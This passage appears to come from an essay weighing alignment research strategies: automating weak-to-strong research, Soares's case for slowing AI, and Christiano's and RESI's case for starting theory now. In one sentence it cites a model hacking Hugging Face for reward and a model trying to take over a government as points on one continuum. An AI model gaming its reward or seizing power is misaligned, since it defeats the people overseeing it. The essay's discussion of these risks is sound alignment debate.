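Supporters of iteration conclude that developers should automate the research they can already measure. In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Leike co-wrote, agents outperformed people at finding ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. This result suggests that automating this kind of research is already practical. Leike also hopes that AI will take over the rest of alignment research, but that depends on whether AI can do the fuzzy work that these experiments leave out.

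Soares favors slowing AI development. His argument that officials can't tell real solutions from false ones matters more if AI can produce convincing proposals faster than people can assess them. A slowdown would give reviewers more time, but it wouldn't by itself enable them to identify the right proposals.

Christiano and RESI want to start on theory now. Christiano doubts that waiting to see how current methods fail would teach researchers much. He sees no conceptually surprising step between a model that hacks Hugging Face for reward and one that tries to take over a government. RESI adds that definitions and impossibility results can improve current systems before any complete theory exists.

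It makes sense to start on the theory now, especially its definitions, whether or not AI becomes good at conceptual work. AI is making proofs easier to produce, but people still have to decide what is worth proving, and they can begin before stronger models arrive. If AI does become good at conceptual work, the loss will be a few years of effort by a small field. If it doesn't, researchers will need those definitions before they can use its proofs.
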